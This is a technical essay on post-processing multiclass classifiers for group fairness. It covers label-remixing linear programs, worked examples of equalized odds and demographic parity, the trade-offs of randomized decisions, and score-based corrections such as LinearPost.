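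The derivation relies on the final label being independent of the true label once the predicted label and the group are fixed. This holds by construction, because the final label is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the predicted label and the group. Hardt and colleagues build the same property into their definition of a derived predictor, which is a possibly random function of the old prediction and the group alone. Putzel and Lee instead treat the independence as an assumption about the base classifier, and mistakenly say that it fails when the predictions are weak, for example completely random. In their workshop slides, *Blackbox Multiclass Fairness* (2022), they say the linear form of the criteria holds "under mild assumptions".

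A weak classifier causes a different problem. If its predictions are random, all the columns of Z are identical, so all the columns of PZ are identical for any P. The equation still holds, but remixing cannot add information to the labels.

The independence would fail if nurses, rather than a die, chose which 10% of the "urgent" patients to move to "soon". They would probably pick the least ill, which might well be better for the patients, but W = PZ would no longer give the error rates.

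### The linear program

In a linear program, the objective and constraints must be weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the entries of the mixing matrices. Z is known from the data, so every entry of W is a weighted sum of these unknowns. Putzel and Lee show that the quantities in all four of their criteria are too.

| Criterion | What must match across groups | The same quantity in terms of P |
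|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term equalized odds | W(i, j) for all i and j | Σ over k of P(i, k) × Z(k, j) |
| Multiclass equal opportunity | W(j, j) for all j | Σ over k of P(j, k) × Z(k, j) |
| Classwise equalized odds | W(j, j) for all j, and the false positive rate for each class c | The sum above, and Σ over k of P(c, k) × V(k, c) |
| Demographic parity | The share of people given each final class i | Σ over k of P(i, k) × q(k) |

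V(k, c) is the rate at which the base classifier predicts k for members of the group who do not belong to class c, and q(k) is the share of the whole group that it puts in class k. An auditor can compute both from the same counts as Z. To switch criteria, the designer replaces one set of equations and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Putzel and Lee contrast this flexibility with an earlier multiclass correction by Denis and colleagues, which handles only demographic parity and only two groups.

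The objective is the expected loss:

loss = Σ over groups a, true classes j and wrong classes i of l(i, j, a) × Pr(group a, true class j) × W(i, j, a)

Here l(i, j, a) is the loss for putting a member of group a in class i when the true class is j. Hardt and colleagues' loss depends only on the two labels, while Putzel and Lee let it depend on the group as well. A hospital could make the loss for sending an urgent patient to the routine queue ten times the loss for sending a routine patient to the urgent one.

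The linear program finds, for each group, a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1 whose columns each sum to one, minimizing the loss while making the chosen quantities match across groups. The designer can also ask for approximate fairness by replacing each equality with a pair of inequalities that allow a difference of up to α, which keeps the program linear.

With C classes and G groups, the mixing matrices have C² × G entries. For two groups, that is 8 entries with two classes, 18 with three, 50 with five and 1,568 with 28. The number of frequencies to estimate from the data grows in the same way, so the method can do badly on new people when the sample is small. Computing time can also become a problem. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) used a different linear program, which works on estimated probabilities, for BiasBios, a dataset of short biographies labeled by occupation. It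 matched only the true positive rates on that dataset, partly to save computation and partly because those rates accounted for most of the disparity.

Once the program has found the mixing matrices, whoever applies them has to draw each person's final label at random, using the probabilities in the column for that person's group and predicted label. Always taking the most probable class in the column loses the equalized-odds guarantee.

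### A more accurate group that cannot copy a less accurate one

With two classes, if the classifier is more accurate for one group on both classes, remixing that group's predicted labels can always reproduce the other group's error rates, provided the classifier does better than chance for the other group. With three classes this can fail, as a small hypothetical example shows, using figures calculated from the definitions above.

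Suppose the three classes are equally common in both groups. For each true class, the table gives the percentages of people the classifier puts in classes 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The last column shows the best solution under term-by-term equalized odds.

| True class | Group A before | Group B before | Both groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 10, 10 | 60, 40, 0 | 55.3, 36.8, 7.9 |
| 2 | 10, 80, 10 | 40, 60, 0 | 36.8, 55.3, 7.9 |
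| 3 | 10, 10, 80 | 20, 20, 60 | 18.4, 18.4, 63.2 |

Group A is right 80% of the time in every class and group B 60% of the time. To copy B, group A needs a mixing matrix P that turns its own confusion matrix into B's. A's matrix has 0.1 in every position and an extra 0.7 on the diagonal, so multiplying it by P gives:

W(i, j) = 0.7 × P(i, j) + 0.1 × (sum of row i of P)

Adding up a row of this equation shows that row i of W has the same sum as row i of P. The equation therefore rearranges to:

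P(i, j) = (W(i, j) − 0.1 × sum of row i of W) / 0.7

The third row of B's matrix is (0, 0, 0.6), which sums to 0.6, so P(3, 1) would have to be (0 − 0.06)/0.7, or about −0.086. A probability cannot be negative, so A's predicted labels cannot be remixed to match B's matrix.

The reason is that B never mistakes class 1 or class 2 for class 3. In group A, people who truly belong to class 1 receive each of the three predicted labels at least 10% of the time. If A's correction ever assigns a final label of 3, whatever the original prediction, some of the people who receive it will belong to class 1. A could therefore match B's absence of these errors only by never predicting class 3.

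Remixing B's labels to match A's error rates also fails. When the classes are equally common, each of B's labels is already the best guess for the people who receive it, so no remixing can raise B's accuracy above 60%. The two groups therefore need a third set of error rates that both can reach.

The formula for P shows where. A can reach a confusion matrix only if every entry is at least a tenth of the sum of its row. B's third row breaks this condition, and the cheapest repair is to move some of B's predictions of 1 and 2 to class 3. If B moves them with probability x, its third row becomes (x, x, 0.6 + 0.4x), which sums to 0.6 + 2.4x. The condition is then:

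x ≥ 0.1 × (0.6 + 2.4x), which gives x ≥ 0.06/0.76 = 3/38, or about 0.079

Moving labels lowers B's accuracy by 0.8x/3, so the program sets x to its smallest feasible value, 3/38. A then reaches the same confusion matrix as B with a mixing matrix whose columns are (12/19, 7/19, 0), (7/19, 12/19, 0) and (2/19, 2/19, 15/19). Both groups end with an accuracy of 11/19 (about 0.579).

The correction lowers B's accuracy by about two percentage points. Among 1,140 members of B, with 380 in each true class, it moves 72 to class 3. Of these, 36 go from a correct label to a wrong one, 12 from a wrong label to the correct one, and 24 from one wrong label to another. Correct predictions therefore fall from 684 to 660. Among 1,140 members of A, the correction changes 360 labels, and correct predictions fall from 912 to 660.

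So the group for which the base classifier is less accurate on every class need not lose accuracy when there are two classes, but it may when there are three. In this example, post-processing makes the predictions for B less accurate so that A's errors can match B's.

The zeros in B's matrix simplify the arithmetic, but the problem does not depend on them. If B's accuracy stayed at 60% in each class and class 3 were wrongly predicted for 5% of the people in each of the other classes, A still could not match B. That error rate would have to be at least 7.5%.

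### Being more accurate is not the same as being more informative

In statistics and economics, copying by random relabeling is called garbling. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines one source of information as a garbling of another if somebody could reproduce its signals by randomly altering the other's, without knowing the truth. B's labels would be a garbling of A's if a valid mixing matrix turned A's confusion matrix into B's. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that a second source is a garbling of a first exactly when every decision maker, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with the first source as with the second.

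Since B's labels are not a garbling of A's, Blackwell's theorem implies that some decision maker is better off with B's labels, despite their lower accuracy. For example, suppose class 3 is a disease that a surgeon treats with an irreversible operation, which does 1 unit of good to a patient who has the disease and 10 units of harm to one who does not. In group B, everyone with a prediction of 3 has the disease, so the surgeon can operate on 60% of those who need it without harming anyone. In group A, one in five patients with that prediction does not have the disease. Operating on a patient with that prediction therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and a surgeon who has only the label should never operate.

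*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's ordering quite demanding and notes that it leaves many pairs of information sources unranked. With three classes, the rates of correct prediction fix only three of the confusion matrix's six free numbers, and the other three can favor the less accurate group.

A more refined summary of performance would not show whether one group can copy another either. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023), which applies Blackwell's comparison to fairness with several groups and classes, considers mutual information, a standard measure of how much a signal reveals about the truth. One source can score at least as high as another on this measure for every mix of true classes and still not be more informative in Blackwell's sense. To find out, a designer has to solve for the mixing matrix and check it for negative entries.

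### What the other criteria would cost

The same example gives very different results under the other three criteria. The figures below assume groups of equal size, which affects only the results for demographic parity.

| Criterion | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Term-by-term equalized odds | 0.579 | 0.579 |
| Classwise equalized odds | 0.579 | 0.579 |
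| Multiclass equal opportunity | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Demographic parity | 0.800 | 0.556 |

Under multiclass equal opportunity B keeps every prediction. A comes down to 60% in each class by keeping each label with probability 5/7 and moving it to each of the other two classes with probability 1/7:

(5/7) × 0.8 + (1/7) × 0.1 + (1/7) × 0.1 = 0.6

B is spared because this criterion does not distinguish between one wrong class and another. Among people truly in class 1, the corrected classifier puts 20% of A's members in class 3 and none of B's. If class 3 leads to the operation, that difference matters most, and the extra two percentage points of accuracy come from leaving it uncorrected.

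The classwise criterion does not help in this case. It pools the two ways of wrongly predicting class 3, but group A can bring the pooled rate to zero only by never predicting class 3, and the lowest-loss compromise is the same as before.

Under demographic parity, the program leaves group A's labels unchanged and changes one in six of B's predictions of classes 1 and 2 to class 3, so that each class makes up a third of the predictions in both groups. This reduces overall accuracy the least, but the entire loss falls on B, whose predictions end up less accurate than under any of the other criteria. If group B were more than 2.1 times as large as group A, the program would change A's labels instead.

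### Why the price of an error matters more with a rare class

Putzel and Lee compare two versions of the loss. In the unweighted version, every error counts as 1, so the program minimizes the overall error rate. In the weighted version, an error counts as 1/Pr(group a, true class j), which cancels the frequency in the loss. The program then maximizes the sum of the diagonal entries over all groups, and each combination of group and true class counts equally, regardless of its size.

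The two versions agree in the example so far because the classes are equally common. Suppose instead that class 3 makes up only 5% of each group and the other two classes share the rest equally. The confusion matrices and fairness constraints stay the same, but under term-by-term equalized odds the unweighted program stops predicting class 3. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.570 in both groups, compared with about 0.557 for the solution in the table. However, it mislabels everyone in class 3, while the table's solution correctly identifies 63% of them.

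The remixed classifier never predicts class 3 when that class's share is below about 7%. Predicting it in group A causes false alarms, which have to be matched in group B, and the false alarms harm more people than the prediction helps. Putzel and Lee also count a classifier that never predicts some class as a trivial solution, and in their simulations the unweighted version produced such classifiers far more often.

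The weighted version keeps the original solution because it ignores how rare the class is. But it also gives a combination of group and class with ten people in the sample as much influence on the objective as one with ten thousand, although the smaller one's error rates are much less certain. When the designer can say how much each mistake harms the person, setting the penalties directly seems better than using either version, because neither distinguishes between a needless operation and a delayed appointment.

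### Using the method

Holistic AI, an open-source library for assessing and improving AI systems, includes the method as LPDebiaserMulticlass. The library's *Linear Program Method for Multiclass* page lists equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity among the available constraints. A user trains a classifier, collects its predictions and picks a constraint, and the software solves the linear program.

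The correction can also change nothing, as it does in Holistic AI's tutorial *Bias Mitigation in US Crime Data*. The tutorial sorts 123 American communities into three levels of violent crime and compares majority-white communities with the rest. After training a model on 98 communities, it applies the linear program with the equal-opportunity constraint and tests the result on the other 25. Accuracy stays at 0.64, and all eight measures of disparity are unchanged, with gaps between 0.58 and 0.86. The accompanying text nevertheless states that post-processing reduced bias and significantly lowered accuracy.

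A likely explanation is that the tutorial estimates Z from the same 98 communities it used to train the model. A model with 125 input variables can fit so few cases almost perfectly. Both groups' confusion matrices then have ones on the diagonal, so the groups already match and the best mixing matrix keeps every label. The errors appear only on new communities, where the program cannot correct them.

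To avoid this, a user should estimate Z from people outside the model's training data. Putzel and Lee used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and predicted each person's label using only the trees that had not been trained on that person.

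## Can exact equality always be reached, and must decisions be random?

The linear program always has a solution, because trivial classifiers meet every criterion it can enforce. Xian and Zhao (2024) note in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that any constant classifier meets them. It is harder to tell whether there is a fair classifier with predictions that still carry information about the true class, and harder still to tell whether it is accurate enough to use.

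### When a non-trivial solution exists

Remixing can always produce an informative classifier that satisfies term-by-term equalized odds if every group's confusion matrix Z is invertible. Invertibility means that a group's predicted class frequencies are enough to work out its true class frequencies.

The proof starts from a lottery that gives class i with probability q(i), where every q(i) is above zero. Let Q be the matrix whose columns all equal q, and let I be the confusion matrix of a perfect classifier, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Now move the lottery's confusion matrix a small step ε towards perfection:

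W = (1 − ε)Q + εI

Each group needs a mixing matrix P with PZ = W, so P must be WZ⁻¹. The columns of Z sum to one, which makes the columns of Z⁻¹ sum to one as well, and it follows that QZ⁻¹ = Q. Therefore:

P = (1 − ε)Q + εZ⁻¹

The columns of P also sum to one. Some entries of Z⁻¹ may be negative, but every entry of Q is positive, so P has no negative entries when ε is small enough, and it is then a valid mixing matrix. If ε is small enough for every group, all the groups reach the same W, and the probability that a person in class i gets the correct label is ε(1 − q(i)) higher than under the lottery. This W also satisfies classwise equalized odds, because the chance of wrongly receiving a given class is the same for everyone outside it.

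The classifier in this proof may perform poorly. In the earlier three-class example, if the lottery picks each class with probability 1/3, the largest workable ε for groups A and B is 1/7. Both groups then have an accuracy of 3/7, or about 43%, compared with 33% for pure guessing and 58% for the linear program's solution.

With two classes, Z is invertible exactly when the group's true and false positive rates differ. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove the two-class result geometrically. If the rates differ in every group, each group's parallelogram extends beyond the diagonal, so the parallelograms all share points off the diagonal. Tang and Zhang say in a footnote that their results extend to more classes but do not write out the proof.

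Any such extension needs a condition on what the model can distinguish in each group. Suppose a triage model cannot distinguish urgent patients from "soon" patients in group A, or "soon" patients from routine ones in group B. Its labels are informative in both groups, but remixing them must treat urgent and "soon" patients alike in A, and "soon" and routine patients alike in B. Making the two groups' confusion matrices match then requires treating all three classes alike, so only trivial solutions remain. With two classes, this problem arises only if the labels are useless in some group. A non-trivial solution can still exist when the model's confusion matrices have no inverse. For example, if the model confused the same two classes in both groups, a corrected classifier could still separate the third class from them.

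Estimated matrices are seldom exactly singular, so nearly singular ones matter more in practice. With two classes, remixing multiplies the difference between a group's true and false positive rates by p₁ − p₀, which is at most 1 in absolute value. The corrected difference must be the same in every group, so it cannot exceed the smallest original difference. If one group has rates of 0.55 and 0.45 and the two classes are equally common, no corrected classifier can exceed 55% accuracy, however well the model works for other groups. Putzel and Lee likewise found that correction often made the classifier useless when the model was close to chance for a minority group. Even where a good non-trivial solution exists, the program may select a trivial one with lower loss, as it did when class 3 was rare.

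### An apparent impossibility result

*Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah, 2020) states that, with more than two classes, one cannot hope to post-process an arbitrary classifier and achieve fairness. Its fairness criteria come from economics. Each person assigns each class a utility, a number for how much they value that outcome. Group equitability requires both groups to get the same average utility from their own outcomes. Group envy-freeness requires the members of each group, on average, to value their own outcomes at least as much as the other group's.

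The theorem is narrower than the statement, because it covers only a designer who does not know the utilities and wants a guarantee that holds for any utilities. Equitability then requires the classifier to give each person every class with equal probability, and envy-freeness in both directions requires it to give everyone the same lottery over classes. The proof for envy-freeness starts with a person who receives some class less often than the other group does on average. If this person cares only about that class and everyone else in that person's group is indifferent between outcomes, the group's average envy is above zero.

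This argument doesn't depend on the number of classes, so it also applies to two. Yet two-class post-processing does achieve equalized odds, and Hossain and colleagues show that equalized odds is a special case of both criteria. In that case the designer knows the utilities, because everyone gets 1 from the positive class and 0 from the negative one.

Term-by-term equalized odds does not depend on private utilities either. If the groups share a confusion matrix, people with the same true class get the same average utility in every group, for any utilities that depend only on the true and predicted classes. The guarantee can fail when utilities vary among people with the same true class. For instance, a wrong referral may be worse for patients who live far from the hospital, and those patients may be concentrated in one group.

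Putzel and Lee reply that the impossibility claim is "not entirely correct, at least in a narrow sense". They argue that post-processing can achieve fairness with several classes if the designer knows how often each combination of true label, predicted label and group occurs, or can estimate this from a large sample. They are right about equalized odds, but this does not refute the theorem, which is about utilities that the designer cannot see. Their linear program always has a solution because constant classifiers satisfy equalized odds, so the existence of a solution does not answer the practical worry either. The invertibility condition shows that a non-trivial solution is available.

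### Why fixed rules rarely match exactly

A mixing matrix is deterministic if each of its columns has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three classes there are 27 such matrices per group, and only the six that relabel the classes still predict every class. Each group can therefore reach at most 27 confusion matrices without randomization, and two groups will share a useful one only by coincidence.

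Tang and Zhang study fixed rules that can use all of a person's features as well as the group. According to their theorem, such a rule satisfies equalized odds only if, for each true class and each prediction, the same share of the class receives that prediction in every group. This condition nearly restates equalized odds. They also require the rule to use every prediction in every group, which wrongly excludes constant classifiers. Equalized odds is hard to satisfy exactly because a fixed rule must give the same prediction to everyone with the same features and group, and the sizes of these sets of people seldom add up to equal shares across groups.

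One of their examples has a single yes-or-no feature and two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60% | 40% |
| Truly positive | 67% | 25% |
| Truly positive people who have the feature | 60% | 20% |
| Truly negative people who have the feature | 40% | 70% |

A fixed rule has four options in each group: approve everyone, refuse everyone, approve those with the feature or approve those without it. Only approving everyone in both groups or refusing everyone in both equalizes the rates. The closest useful combination approves people with the feature in the first group and people without it in the second. The true positive rates are then 0.6 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, and the false positive rates are 0.4 and 0.3. Randomly changing some of the second group's decisions removes the difference. If each "yes" in that group is kept with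 probability 0.68 and each "no" is changed to a "yes" with probability 0.28, its rates become 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the first group's.

Tang and Zhang also simulated this example ten times with samples of 500 people, comparing a fixed and a random classifier, each produced by a training-time method. The fixed classifier had an accuracy of 0.55 and a largest gap of 0.34 between the groups' rates, while the random one had an accuracy of 0.54 and a gap of 0.03. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of randomness, because the fixed combination described above has an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of only 0.2.

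The base model in the same simulation had an accuracy of 0.71 and a gap of 1.0, the largest possible. These figures almost exactly match those of the most accurate rule, which approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second. Under that rule, the true and false positive rates are equal within each group, so remixing the labels can yield only trivial classifiers. Remixing can correct labels only if they are informative within each group, not just across the whole population.

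A finely graded score allows more possible fixed rules. Hardt and colleagues describe a favourable case, which they call matching ROC curves. Suppose that, for each true label, one group's scores have the same distribution as the other's but shifted down 20 points. Setting that group's threshold 20 points lower then equalizes the error rates without randomness.

Even when the curves do not match, a lender that needs to approve 40% of the people between two thresholds could approve those whose score ends in 0, 1, 2 or 3. With enough decimal places, such a rule can come as close to equal rates as the lender likes. But this is effectively a lottery, because the last digit of a score has nothing to do with whether someone will repay.

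### Why not choose the most likely label?

A designer can avoid randomness by solving the linear program and then always assigning the most likely class in each column, but Putzel and Lee warn that this can reproduce the base classifier exactly. In the two-class example, the correction keeps 70% of group A's positive predictions and 80% of its negative ones, so the most likely outcome in both cases is to keep the label. Everyone then gets their original prediction, and the gaps between the groups return in full. The same happens in the three-class example, where every column of both groups' mixing matrices has its largest entry on the diagonal.

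The shortcut can also move too many people. If a column gives class 1 a probability of 0.45 and class 2 a probability of 0.55, the shortcut moves everyone with that predicted label to class 2, when the correction was to move only 55% of them.

### The objection to chance

Random decisions mean that two people in the same group with identical data can get different outcomes. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for a credit score corrected with two thresholds. A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has a 50% chance of a loan, and so does one with a score of 25, who is 6.6 times more likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being almost exactly as likely to default as the one with 25.

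Small and colleagues also object that the correction gives some black applicants a 97.2% chance of a loan but never gives a white applicant that chance, and that it never gives a black applicant a 50% chance. This objection seems weaker, because white applicants above the upper threshold are certain to get a loan. The jump at 25 is harder to defend.

Applicants can also exploit randomized decisions. Tang and Zhang imagine a client who keeps asking the bank to rerun the model until it approves the loan. If everyone between the thresholds did this, only the lower threshold would matter, and equalized odds would generally fail.

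Remixed labels have the same weakness. Suppose everyone in the two-class example applies three times and needs only one "yes". Group A's true positive rate rises from 0.60 to 0.88 and its false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.59. Group B's decisions involve no chance, so its rates stay at 0.60 and 0.30, and the gaps between the groups become wider than before the correction. A lender can prevent this by making one random draw per person and storing the result, but similar people will still get different answers.

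Random draws also do not produce exact equality among the people being decided about. If group A has 500 truly positive members, the correction gives them a true positive rate of 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across sets of draws.

### What the replies give up

Small and colleagues keep the lottery but replace the flat 50% chance between the thresholds with a curve that rises with the score. They choose the curve so that the group's error rates stay the same. Applicants with similar scores then have similar chances, and a better score never lowers an applicant's chances. However, two identical applicants can still get different decisions, and the method doesn't work when the model gives only a label, because it needs a score.

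Xian and Zhao suggest avoiding randomness by accepting a tolerance, so that the groups' rates need only be close. Identical people then get identical decisions, but some inequality between the groups remains. The amount depends on how many fixed rules are available. With labels alone, this approach achieves almost nothing. In the three-class example, the best fixed rule that still predicts every class leaves all the labels unchanged, which requires a tolerance of 0.3, so the designer would have to accept the original disparity.

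Models that output scores can also use a nearly deterministic rule. Xian and Zhao add a tiny random amount to each class's estimated risk, mainly to break ties, so most people get the same decision every time. Decisions for people on a boundary are still random. When the better-predicted group needs substantial randomness to match the other, the fitted correction amplifies the noise for that group, and the rule is no longer close to deterministic.

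A calculation can also replace the random draw. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) study how well a fixed classifier can imitate a random one. Their method uses hashing, which turns each person's data into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random but is always the same for the same data. A person whose probability of a "yes" is 0.7 gets a "yes" if the number is at most 0.7. For three classes, the method can divide the range from 0 to 1 among them in the proportions given by the mixing matrix. People with the same data then get the same decision, and the group's totals are close to the intended ones if the data distinguish people finely enough.

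Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can treat people who are similar but not identical almost as arbitrarily as possible. When everyone's probability is near one half, two people who differ only in some trivial detail get different decisions about half the time.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, which draws one random number for everybody and approves each person whose probability is at least that high. This preserves similar treatment but approximates the group totals less well, and it fails badly for remixed labels. In group A of the two-class example, the only probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, so the draw has a 20% chance of approving everyone in the group, a 30% chance of refusing everyone and a 50% chance of leaving the original labels unchanged. The error rates are right when averaged over many draws, but the lender draws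 only once, and none of the three outcomes gives group A the same error rates as group B.

Wu and colleagues propose a compromise between the two methods, a form of hashing that usually gives similar people the same number. With high probability it keeps the totals close to the intended ones and treats similar people only a little less similarly. The designer needs people's features and a measure of how alike two people are. Hardt and colleagues observe that such a measure can be difficult to find, and designed equalized odds to work without one.

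## What replaces the threshold when the model gives a score for every class?

A triage model with three classes can output a score vector of three probabilities for each patient, for example 0.45 for urgent, 0.35 for soon and 0.20 for routine. Below, f(i) is the score for class i, not a false positive rate. Because the scores sum to one, every score vector is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one class.

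With two classes, the possible scores lie on a line, and one cut-off divides it. With three classes, the possible scores form a triangle, which one cut-off cannot divide into three regions. A classifier that picks the class with the highest score divides the triangle along a Y-shaped boundary whose arms meet at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A fair correction redraws this boundary separately for each group, and the fairness criterion determines which changes are useful.

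### Demographic parity shifts each class by a fixed amount

Researchers solved the problem for demographic parity first. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, derived the most accurate rule for two groups. It adds a fixed offset to each class score and then picks the highest total. If groups A and B make up shares p(A) and p(B) of the population, the rule picks the class i that maximises:

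f(i) − b(i) / p(A) for members of A

f(i) + b(i) / p(B) for members of B

The numbers b(i) are the same in both formulas, so if a class becomes harder to receive in one group, it becomes easier in the other. If A is a quarter of the population and b(1) is 0.03, the rule subtracts 0.12 from the class 1 scores of A's members and adds 0.04 to those of B's members. The smaller group gets the larger offset because changing its share of class 1 predictions by one percentage point means relabeling fewer people, so the rule can allow a larger loss on each of them.

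Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, derived the same kind of rule for any number of groups using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Each person moves from their score vector to a corner of the triangle. The cost of moving to corner i is 1 − f(i), the probability that class i is wrong. If the designer fixes the share of a group assigned to each class, the lowest-cost way to move everyone gives the lowest possible error rate for those shares.

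Exact demographic parity requires the share of people assigned to each class to be the same in every group. The designer therefore chooses the shares that minimize the total loss across groups, with each group weighted by its size. If the classifier assigns too few people in a group to class 2, the designer raises that group's offset for class 2 until enough of them are assigned to it.

Under this rule, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is the line where f(1) − f(2) equals some constant. Changing the constant moves the line without tilting it, so the whole Y slides across the triangle and its arms keep their directions. To fit a rule that also covers new people, Xian and colleagues solve the transport problem for a sample of people and then look for a position of the Y that reproduces the sample's assignments.

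Demographic parity does not depend on the true classes. Xian and colleagues show that their rule therefore gives the groups the required shares however bad the scores are, and that bad scores only reduce accuracy.

### The linear program for equalized odds

Equalized odds counts each person only towards the error rates for their true class, whereas demographic parity counts each person once towards their group's share of each prediction. The true class is unknown when the prediction is made, so the method estimates it from the score vector. A patient with scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 counts as 0.45 of an urgent patient, 0.35 of a "soon" patient and 0.20 of a routine one.

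LinearPost, a method by Xian and Zhao, builds on this idea. It covers several fairness criteria, but the derivation below is for term-by-term equalized odds with the group known. Let π(i) be the probability that the corrected classifier puts a given person in class i. This probability can differ from person to person. The corrected classifier's confusion matrix for group a is then:

P(i | j, a) = (average of f(j) × π(i) over group a) / (average of f(j) over group a)

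The numerator is the estimated share of the group that truly belongs to class j and receives class i. The denominator is the estimated share that belongs to class j. The scores are fixed, so every error rate is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities, and so is the expected error. The best fair classifier therefore solves a linear program:

minimise the average over everyone of Σ over i of (1 − f(i)) × π(i)

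subject to | P(i | j, a) − q(i, j) | ≤ α/2 for all i, j and a

Each person's probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to one. The reference values q(i, j) are variables in the program. If two groups' rates are both within α/2 of the same reference value, they are within the tolerance α of each other, so the program doesn't need a separate constraint for every pair of groups.

A solution to this program gives probabilities only for the people in the sample. To get a rule for everybody else, Xian and Zhao turn to the dual, a second linear program that every linear program has and whose unknowns act as prices on the constraints of the first. Let c(i, j, a) be the price on the rate P(i | j, a). A positive price is a charge for raising that rate, and a negative price is a subsidy. For each i and j, the prices must sum to zero over the groups. Dividing a price by the share of the population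 that is in group a and truly in class j converts it into a weight per person:

w(i, j) = c(i, j, a) / P(group a, true class j)

Each group has its own table of weights. Once the prices are fixed, putting a person in class i has a total cost of:

cost(i) = (1 − f(i)) + Σ over j of f(j) × w(i, j)

The first part is the risk of an error, and Xian and Zhao call the second part the "fairness risk". The dual also has one unknown φ for each person, which may not exceed that person's cost for any class. The dual program is:

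maximise the average of φ over everyone − (α/2) × Σ over i, j and a of | c(i, j, a) |

### Why the best class has the lowest total cost

Subtracting the dual's objective from the original program's objective leaves the sum of two quantities:

the average over everyone of Σ over i of π(i) × (cost(i) − φ)

Σ over i, j and a of [ (α/2) × | c(i, j, a) | − c(i, j, a) × (P(i | j, a) − q(i, j)) ]

The first quantity cannot be negative because φ is never above any of the person's costs, and the second cannot be negative because no rate is more than α/2 from its reference value. By a standard theorem, the two programs have equal objectives at their solutions, so both quantities are zero there, and so is every term in them. This property is called complementary slackness.

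It follows from the first quantity that if a person has any chance of receiving class i, then cost(i) equals φ. Since φ is no higher than the cost of any other class, class i must be among the cheapest for that person. When there is only one cheapest class, the person receives it for certain. Dropping the constant 1 and reversing the signs turns the rule into one about scores. The corrected classifier picks the class i with the highest adjusted score:

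adjusted score of class i = f(i) − Σ over j of f(j) × w(i, j)

Under equalized odds, the adjustment to one class's score depends on the scores for all classes, so the correction is a matrix that multiplies the whole score vector. Let w(i, j) be the weight on class j's score in the adjustment for class i. Demographic parity is the special case in which w(i, j) is the same for every true class j. Because the scores sum to one, the adjustment for each class is then a constant offset, the same for everyone in the group.

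The second quantity shows where the weights come from. With two groups and a positive tolerance α, an error has a nonzero weight only if the corrected groups' rates of that error differ by exactly α, and the penalty falls on the group with the higher rate.

Adding the same number to w(i, j) for every class i changes all the adjusted scores equally, so it does not affect the decision. That leaves C − 1 free weights for each of the C true classes. Because the Lagrange multipliers sum to zero over the groups, the last group's weights follow from the others. With G groups, the rule therefore has C(C − 1)(G − 1) free weights, the same as the number of independent equalities in term-by-term equalized odds.

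### A worked example

Suppose that in one group w(1, 2) = 0.3, w(2, 2) = −0.1 and all other weights are zero. The group's members who truly belong to class 2 are too often put in class 1 and too seldom in class 2, compared with the other group. The correction charges for the error and subsidises the correct prediction:

adjusted score of class 1 = f(1) − 0.3 × f(2)

adjusted score of class 2 = f(2) + 0.1 × f(2)

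The score for class 3 does not change. The table applies this to four people whom the base classifier puts in class 1.

| Original scores | Adjusted scores | Corrected class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.345, 0.385, 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.45, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.39, 0.22, 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.44, 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.43, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.27 | 1 |

The people in the top two rows have the same score for class 1, but only the one who is more likely to belong to class 2 moves. An offset could have done that too, but it could not produce the results in the bottom two rows. In the third row, class 1 leads class 2 by 0.15 and the person moves, while in the fourth it leads by only 0.13 and the person stays. An offset large enough to move the person in the third row would also move the person in the fourth.

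The matrix compares the two scores by their ratio, so it can separate cases that an offset cannot. It ranks class 2 above class 1 whenever f(1) is less than 1.4 times f(2). On the triangle, this rotates the boundary between the two classes about the class 3 corner, whereas an offset would shift it sideways. A person with a high score for class 2 counts for more in the error rates that need correcting, so the rule gives up more accuracy to change that person's predicted class.

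The other group's weights have the opposite signs. If it contains twice as many people in class 2, its weights are half as large, at −0.15 and 0.05. Class 1 then ranks above class 2 in that group whenever f(1) is more than 0.8 times f(2). A member with scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 receives class 1, even though class 2 is more likely. The correction closes the gap by changing predictions in both groups, which includes deliberately making some predictions worse for the better-treated group.

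### Fitting the rule

LinearPost needs calibrated scores. Scores are calibrated within a group if, among members with the same score vector, the share who belong to each class equals the score for that class. Xian and Zhao recommend recalibrating the scores on labeled data when the designer wants a high level of fairness. The designer then takes a sample of people the model was not trained on, solves the linear program for them and converts its dual values into weights. This stage needs no true labels because it uses the scores instead.

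That convenience carries a risk that label remixing avoids. Putzel and Lee's program uses the true labels of a sample, so it corrects the errors the model made on that sample, whereas LinearPost corrects the errors implied by the scores. If a model gives members of one group a score of 0.8 for a class to which only 70% of them belong, LinearPost equalizes the wrong rates. If the scores are calibrated within each group, the estimated rates are right on average, and the rule can be exactly fair even if a better model could have separated the classes more sharply.

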